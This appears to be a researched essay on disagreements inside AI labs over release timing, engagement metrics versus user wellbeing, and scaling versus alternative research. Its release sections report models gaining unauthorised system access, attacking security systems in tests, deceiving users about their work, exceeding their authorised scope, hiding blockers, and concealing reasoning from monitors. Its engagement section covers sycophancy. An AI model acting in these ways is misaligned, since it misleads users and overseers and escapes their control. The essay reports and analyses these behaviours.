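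At Google, two employees who wanted to release a chatbot lost the argument and left. Daniel De Freitas had built the chatbot, first called Meena and later LaMDA, and worked on it with Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind modern language models. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives had refused several requests to let outsiders use it, and had said at least once that it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public the following year. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff in December 2022 that wrong answers from a chatbot would put Google's reputation at greater risk than a start-up's, according to CNBC.

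In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought both of its founders back to Google. Supporters of early release can fairly argue that waiting cost Google that money. But two months later, a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. If her allegations are true, this is the kind of harm a cautious executive might have feared.

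Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of launching it, because Amodei feared that a launch would set off a race between companies. Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to release one of their own within weeks. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Some OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A million people signed up in five days. Google's managers declared a "code red", and both Google and Anthropic opened chatbots to the public in March 2023.

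ChatGPT is the best evidence that a launch speeds up rivals. Anthropic held its own model back, but this did not prevent the race, and a rumour about the unreleased model seems to have helped start it. Holding a model back has less effect on competitors if they know it exists. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and two co-authors still praised the delay as a credible sign of restraint, because Anthropic had given something up by waiting. They contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have provoked. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that he suspected the decision had been right but did not think it was clear-cut.

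### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for severe risks, which they completed in a week. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

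An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but admitted that the timing was squeezed and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. Because this person was defending the process, the admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous complaints. OpenAI's August safety report rated GPT-4o's overall risk as "medium", low enough for release under the company's rules. The launch date clearly affected how staff tested the model, but another month may not have changed the decision.

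### Restricted access and training pauses in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would be dangerous. These organisations included large technology companies that maintain widely used software, and early access gave them a head start on repairing their systems. Anthropic can also withdraw access if something goes wrong. But this approach works only if the head start is long enough, and it protects the chosen organisations sooner than everyone else.

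During the summer, several labs reported that their models had gained access to outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently. On 14 August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public. Anthropic replied that its commitment to safety had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that would make a pause necessary.

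Toner, who had by then left OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. She argued that labs should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards and need not set the length of a delay in advance. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the pause. If he is right, researchers' ability to leave gave them some influence over the training schedule, much as Hirschman would have predicted.

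The pause delayed OpenAI by weeks. On 28 August it restarted the large training run it had paused, although some smaller experiments had to wait longer. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. Both the staff who wanted a release and those who wanted more safeguards could claim some success.

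OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one of the company's tests, researchers gave models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute published less reassuring results. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations, more often than previous OpenAI models had. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team for such tests, pointed out that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

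The two sets of tests put Astra in different situations, so both results can be accurate. They are still awkward for OpenAI, whose own tests had made the model look much better before its release.

On 25 September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again, after disclosing that it was reviewing further incidents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quoted the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again. By then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, but President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", which left any slowdown up to the companies.

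### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days later OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two respects and was not reliable enough to release (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

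The first problem was deception, as GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had done. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would continue with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. The two problems make each other worse, since a user who is misled about the work may never learn that the model went too far. Both also matter more in a model that people leave to work unsupervised.

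Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Jain explained the decision publicly, but OpenAI's leadership had the final say. OpenAI did not cancel the whole generation of models. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) includes the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol in a price comparison, so that model did go on sale. OpenAI also said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults.

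Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Jackson was not convinced, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. The announcement also came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, a bad time to lose a new product. OpenAI stood to lose money from the decision, which makes it better evidence of the company's intentions than a statement of principle would be.

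Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right choice but should not have been the one making it. He based this partly on OpenAI's record, because it had repeatedly failed to secure its models during development and had been slow to report at least one incident. But his main argument would apply to any company, since the best model on the market earns a great deal of money and competitors may take advantage of a delay. He wanted governments to assess models and decide which were safe enough to release. A federal review already existed in August, but it was voluntary, and Axios noted that its details were not public. An official reviewer would also need staff who could test these models as well as the companies can, and even the companies' own tests had just given a misleading impression of GPT-6 Astra.

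OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work and scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". These omissions resemble the dishonesty that was one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI evidently did not require a clean record on honesty before a launch.

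*OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for its ability to help improve AI. Competition had not eased while OpenAI worked on the faults. According to Willison, the new model cost 20% less to use than GPT-6 Astra and the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### Keep it inside, sell less of it, or stop

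A week later, the argument had moved on to models that neither company had released. *Scoop*, an Axios report of 24 November (Mills, 2026), draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described models far more powerful than the public ones and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These anonymous accounts don't show how common such views are.

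One proposal was to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the company. This would prevent outsiders from misusing them, and researchers could continue to benefit from them. It would also give up most of the intended benefits of early release, since the public couldn't find faults or adapt, and the company would have a powerful tool that nobody else could examine. An Anthropic spokesperson raised a different objection: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered how its own staff used a model. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow more time for security work. The spokesperson's objection is strong because unreleased models had caused some of the year's most serious incidents.

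A second possibility was to keep the strongest models inside the company but sell narrower products based on them, for example for business, science or mathematics. The company would still earn money, and customers would get some of the benefit. But the full model would still run inside the company, so this proposal does not answer Anthropic's objection either.

Staff who wanted to stop training had a more basic worry about deception. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then fail. Her sources said researchers had already seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to satisfy human monitors. If this gets worse, waiting will not help much, because the usual case for holding a model back assumes that more testing will eventually show whether it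 is safe.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Neither reply was a promise to stop, and a company that stopped alone could, like Ruth, only guess what its rival would do. Altman strongly and publicly supported a proposal by Pachocki, his chief scientist, for industry-wide limits on AI development. Such limits would help only if the other companies accepted them.

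## Engagement metrics against user wellbeing

A company has to decide what to train its chatbot for. Product staff at OpenAI watch how often people return to ChatGPT, reasonably assuming that people come back to things that help them. But usage figures don't show why people return, and some colleagues object that people also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them or because they have come to depend on it.

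### How a company tunes a chatbot

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, engineers tested many small post-training changes separately and then combined them into one model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the April 2025 update. Engineers made many candidate versions and gave the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety to some users in a live comparison, or A/B test. In such tests, staff compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies, and patterns of use such as retention, the share of users who come back the next day or week.

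In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to start tracking how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, a product manager who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial. Researchers were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and some did not see why the number of users mattered.

User ratings can affect training as well as the choice between finished versions, since they can be one of the reward signals in reinforcement learning. With just two signals, a reply's score might be:

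reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Here quality is an expert's judgement of the reply, approval is how much the user likes it, and w is the weight on approval. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. One reply corrects the mistake and earns 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval. Another praises the plan and earns 0.6 and 0.9. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Weight on approval | Corrective reply | Flattering reply |
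|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 29% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The corrective reply scores 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The scores are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, which makes w about 29%. Above that weight, training pushes the model towards flattery.

A team can cross this point without meaning to. Suppose quality has 80 points of weight and approval has 20, so the corrective reply scores higher. An engineer then adds a third signal, worth 15 points, that happens to favour the same replies as approval. Together, approval and the new signal have 35 points out of 115, or about 30%, and the flattering reply now scores slightly higher, although nobody reduced the points for quality.

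### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of its April update is similar. Engineers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or their interests.

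Colleagues called the winning candidate HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the live test preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

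OpenAI's account is milder. It acknowledged that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly "off", but wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The two accounts may be compatible if staff discussed flattery on Slack but never recorded it as a formal test result. They differ on how clear the warning was, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making it sound vague.

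The objectors also had no data to counter the retention figures. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few experts' subjective impressions. It launched the update and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

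OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained about the flattery. One who asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" got the reply that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version, GG, was also sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman said had made the chatbot too flattering. But it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The company had other warnings in March, when Altman and other leaders were getting emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations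 for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users opt in to early testing, and treat problems of personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. On paper, the last change gives the Model Behavior team the influence it lacked in April. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction is a less certain remedy, because someone who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

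### What the studies found

A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the company's first research on users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes in full a trial that was part of this research. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

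People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month, after adjusting for how they had started. The relationships were fairly weak. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and the change in how much people socialised, so time accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

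The trial cannot show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because the researchers chose which chatbot each person got but not how long they used it. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, which suggests that some of the link arises because less social people use chatbots more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and more than half of the 2,539 people recruited did not complete it.

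One result supports the designers of friendlier chatbots. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those using the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. But the engaging voice kept people talking longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm the voice does by increasing use.

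Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over more than three million real conversations and received 4,076 survey replies. Even among heavy users of the voice feature, most rarely or never showed the emotional signs the classifiers looked for, such as affection towards the chatbot, but a small group showed them regularly. A/B tests usually report an average across all users, which could easily miss that group.

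OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so these percentages come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups can overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

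These figures estimate how many people showed signs of trouble, and many of those people would have been ill or suicidal even if they had never used ChatGPT. The signs are also so rare that small detection errors can greatly distort the estimates. A detector that wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 healthy users would produce a figure above 0.07% from those errors alone. It could also miss people who hide their symptoms. Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking.

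The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide and whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which carries weight because it was facing a lawsuit. Individual cases can show how a safeguard failed, but not how often ChatGPT makes people worse or helps them.

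Experiments on sycophancy give better evidence about cause. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared the advice of 11 models with that of people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

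The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

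Random assignment makes it likely that the flattery caused these differences. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after a conversation, and did not check whether they later apologised. The quarrels were also fairly minor, so the result provides little evidence about psychosis or suicide. The ratings are probably more important to the argument inside a lab, since they support Model Behavior's suspicion that a version can win an A/B test partly because it gives worse advice.

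### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025. The model flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas. When clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Many users were unhappy. Some found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* pointed out that people could form powerful attachments to a model without having any delusions about it. Turley admitted that taking GPT-4o away without a transition had been a mistake. The protests continued in September, when OpenAI began testing a system that moved emotional conversations to a different model partway through. Turley said the system was meant to handle those conversations with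 extra care (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The product side's best argument comes from these users. They were adults who knew what they liked, and a company that removes a companion from someone lonely may also do harm. But their protest does not show that GPT-4o was good for them, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbot that gave them worse advice.

In October, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all staff. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said OpenAI was under its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The goals in a linked memo included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and that the fact that people returned showed ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". Eliezer Yudkowsky,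 a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, had taken the opposite view that summer, telling the New York Times that a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation like "an additional monthly user" (quoted in Longreads, 2025).

Staff can meet a target for daily users by making answers faster or more accurate, as well as by making them more flattering. But the target makes it harder for a team to accept a loss of users. A safety researcher who proposes a change that would reduce daily users by 1% now has to ask product staff to miss their goal.

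In December, Altman postponed advertising and other projects in a "code red" so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT, PPC Land reported, so not all the pressure came from a wish for quick revenue. By then both sides had gained something, as OpenAI had a formal target for usage and had added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In January 2026 the company made ChatGPT's default personality more conversational again, and users could adjust its warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month.

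### Adult content and companions

OpenAI's staff argued about emotional dependence well before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika, an app that lets people create an AI friend, used one of OpenAI's language models. Many users fell in love with their companions and had sexual conversations with them. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, some users wrote in distress that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts.

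Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others argued in memos and on Slack that supplying Replika was too risky. Other employees thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests and the 2021 ban support her claim, since both came years before the 2025 cases.

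The argument for adult choice prevailed next. According to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, Altman announced on 14 October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. He said the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users might be unusually attached to the chatbot. It planned to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing, but only after announcing the change. OpenAI missed the December date, and by early 2026 it had introduced age prediction in most of its markets but not the adult version.

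Age checks address only part of Krueger's objection. They can keep children out, but the Replika users who worried her included adults, and a lonely or depressed adult would pass the check.

Competitors have also built companions. In July 2025, xAI added animated characters to its Grok app, including one that was openly flirtatious. A month later, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passage. Legal, policy and engineering staff had all approved the rules, so product managers had not overruled them.

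### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives a company another reason to want people to return, because each visit is a chance to show them ads. OpenAI tried to address this concern in advance. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that no ads would appear near topics such as mental health. It also stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

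This is compatible with the target in Turley's memo, which was for daily users rather than minutes of use. Someone who asks one question every morning counts as a daily user but spends very little time. In the MIT trial, longer use was associated with worse outcomes, so a promise about time is more relevant to wellbeing than one about visits would be. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI keeps the promise about time.

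OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years working on how the company built and priced models and on early safety policies, resigned on the day the ad tests began in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In her New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that ads were not wrong in themselves and that the first ones would probably follow OpenAI's rules. She worried that revenue would give the company strong reasons to override those rules later, as she thought had happened at Facebook. She also thought ChatGPT users had revealed their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs partly because they believed the chatbot had no hidden agenda.

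Hitzig said that OpenAI was already optimising for daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. She cited published reports for the first claim and presented the second as likely, not as something she had seen, so her statement is weaker evidence than her position might suggest.

OpenAI's main defence is that advertising funds access for people who cannot afford a subscription. When Anthropic mocked chatbot advertising in Super Bowl commercials, Altman called the company "dishonest" and accused it of selling an expensive product to rich people, according to AIChief. Hitzig accepted part of this, noting that the top subscriptions at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cost $200 or more a month. But she rejected the idea that the only options are to run advertising or exclude people who cannot pay. She suggested, for example, that businesses that replace workers with AI could pay a surcharge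 to fund free access, that an independent board could have binding power over how advertisers benefit from people's conversations, or that a cooperative could hold the data on users' behalf.

OpenAI has not adopted these proposals, and its advertising business has grown quickly. By the end of August, the business was earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is at most about a dollar a year for each of OpenAI's more than one billion weekly users, which leaves a lot of room to increase revenue per user. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, although The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 83 countries.

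The wording of OpenAI's published rules has held so far, and the company still promises that advertising does not affect answers. But depending on the country and a user's settings, its system can now choose advertisements using a person's wider activity in ChatGPT as well as the current conversation, and the company wants businesses to interact with users in "more native ways". Hitzig might see this as the start of the erosion she predicted, although OpenAI's January post had already mentioned personalisation and the possibility of asking an advertisement questions. The company also reports that its measures of users' trust have remained strong. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* described the company's privacy claims as stated principles, not audited facts, and the same caution applies to its report on trust.

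## Scaling language models against other research bets

Researchers disagree about what to build next. Some think that larger language models, with more training data and reinforcement learning on top, will lead to general intelligence. Others think something important is missing, perhaps a world model (an internal simulation that lets a system predict what its actions will cause), the ability to keep learning from experience, or a new architecture that needs far less data.

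Many researchers take a middle position. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in late 2025 that his lab put about half its effort into scaling and half into new ideas. But a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months, and researchers who get none may never find out whether their ideas would have worked.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for language models in 2023 by saying that predicting text well enough requires some understanding of what it describes. He gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective naming the murderer. To predict the name reliably, a model must have followed the plot and the clues. His successor, Pachocki (2026), argued similarly in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques use the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large body of data. Sceptics reply that a model can often predict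 text by shortcuts, and that much of what people know is never written down.

### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 a DeepMind team published a formula that both camps could cite. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this equation to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

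L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next.

The constant 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, so the second term is the penalty for a model of limited size. D is the number of training tokens, and the third term is the penalty for limited training data.

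The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means about 3.16 times as many of each. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, the size penalty is 0.0835 and the data penalty is 0.1632, which gives a loss of 1.937. With ten times the compute, the penalties fall to 0.0564 and 0.1182, and the loss falls to 1.865.

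| Compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above 1.69 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0.247 | |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.175 | 0.072 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.124 | 0.051 |

Supporters of scaling can point out that each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss that a better model could avoid. Sceptics can reply that the second increase requires ten times as much compute as the first and reduces the loss by less. The first increase raises the geometric mean probability the model gives to the correct next token only from about 14.4% to 15.5%. The formula also cannot predict what a model with a loss of 1.865 will be able to do that its predecessor could not.

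Chinchilla succeeded because DeepMind struck a better balance between model size and training data. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan, working with OpenAI, had recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

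The equation is now mainly of historical interest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to training runs that used little compute and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute grew. Companies also depart from its recipe on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the recipe minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model with much more training is cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Han write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) that frontier models use up to 100 times more data for their size than the recipe recommends.

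### OpenAI: robots, games and language

OpenAI's early research extended beyond language models. In 2019 its software beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and its robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. Both systems used reinforcement learning. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that Dario Amodei, then the research director, ran the teams like an investor's portfolio. The language team was betting that a system could learn a great deal about the world from text alone, and the robotics team that intelligence needs a body.

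The bet on scaling language models won out. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a much larger model could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI closed its robotics team, and Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led it, explained in 2021 that progress was much faster where data was plentiful. Robots produce little data compared with the enormous amounts of text already available on the internet. Zaremba's account carries some weight because he was defending the closure of his own team, although he was still an OpenAI executive. OpenAI later started a new robotics group.

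Reinforcement learning returned in a different form in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Researchers had rewarded it for reaching correct answers, much as they had once rewarded a program for winning at Dota. On a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Pachocki, who had led research on the Dota system, helped lead this work. He could reasonably regard o1 as a success for both the language and game-playing bets.

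Jerry Tworek, who joined OpenAI in 2019, also worked on both the robot hand and models that write code, and he became a leader of the reasoning work. In January 2026 he announced that he was leaving to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. A month later the Financial Times reported that he had asked for more compute and staff to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning without forgetting what it already knows. According to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI's leaders refused, and Pachocki thought the existing approach to language models was more promising than Tworek's.

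Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that long-term foundational research still received most of the company's compute. A company can devote most of its compute to such research and still reject a particular project, so his reply is consistent with the report. Tworek later founded a company, Core Automation, to pursue his approach.

### Yann LeCun's case against language models

Meta had a more public disagreement. Yann LeCun, who founded the company's research lab in 2013 and shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

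One of his arguments was that long answers from a language model should almost always fail because errors accumulate. The model produces one token at a time, so if each token has a 1% chance of leading the answer astray, the chance that 100 tokens contain no such mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. Reasoning models often backtrack after a mistake, and a programmer can have other software check each step.

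LeCun's argument about data is stronger. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. Most of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children also learn to reason, so the number of bytes may not matter much. But children learn how objects move and how to handle them with almost no text. LeCun wanted to train systems on video to predict how a simplified internal description of the scene would change, ignoring details such as the exact movement of every leaf.

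Meta tested a world model called V-JEPA 2 in 2025. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It planned how a robot arm should pick up and place unfamiliar objects in settings it had not seen, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is evidence that a world model can work with little robot data, but moving objects on a table is far from general intelligence.

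At least one of LeCun's predictions about learning from text soon proved wrong. In January 2022 he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could explain this by 2023. His wider point may still hold, since describing what happens to the object is easier than getting a robot to move it.

LeCun lost influence as language models became more important to Meta. A small group in his laboratory developed the first Llama model, but a separate product group took over later versions. After Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025, Meta reorganised its AI work and put LeCun under Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old founder of a data-labelling company. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave and start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company devoted to world models.

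He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that language models were "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence", and that some people at Meta would have preferred him not to say so. This is only his account. Meta had funded his alternative for many years, and its executives could reasonably ask why competitors were advancing faster with the method he rejected.

### Learning from experience at Google

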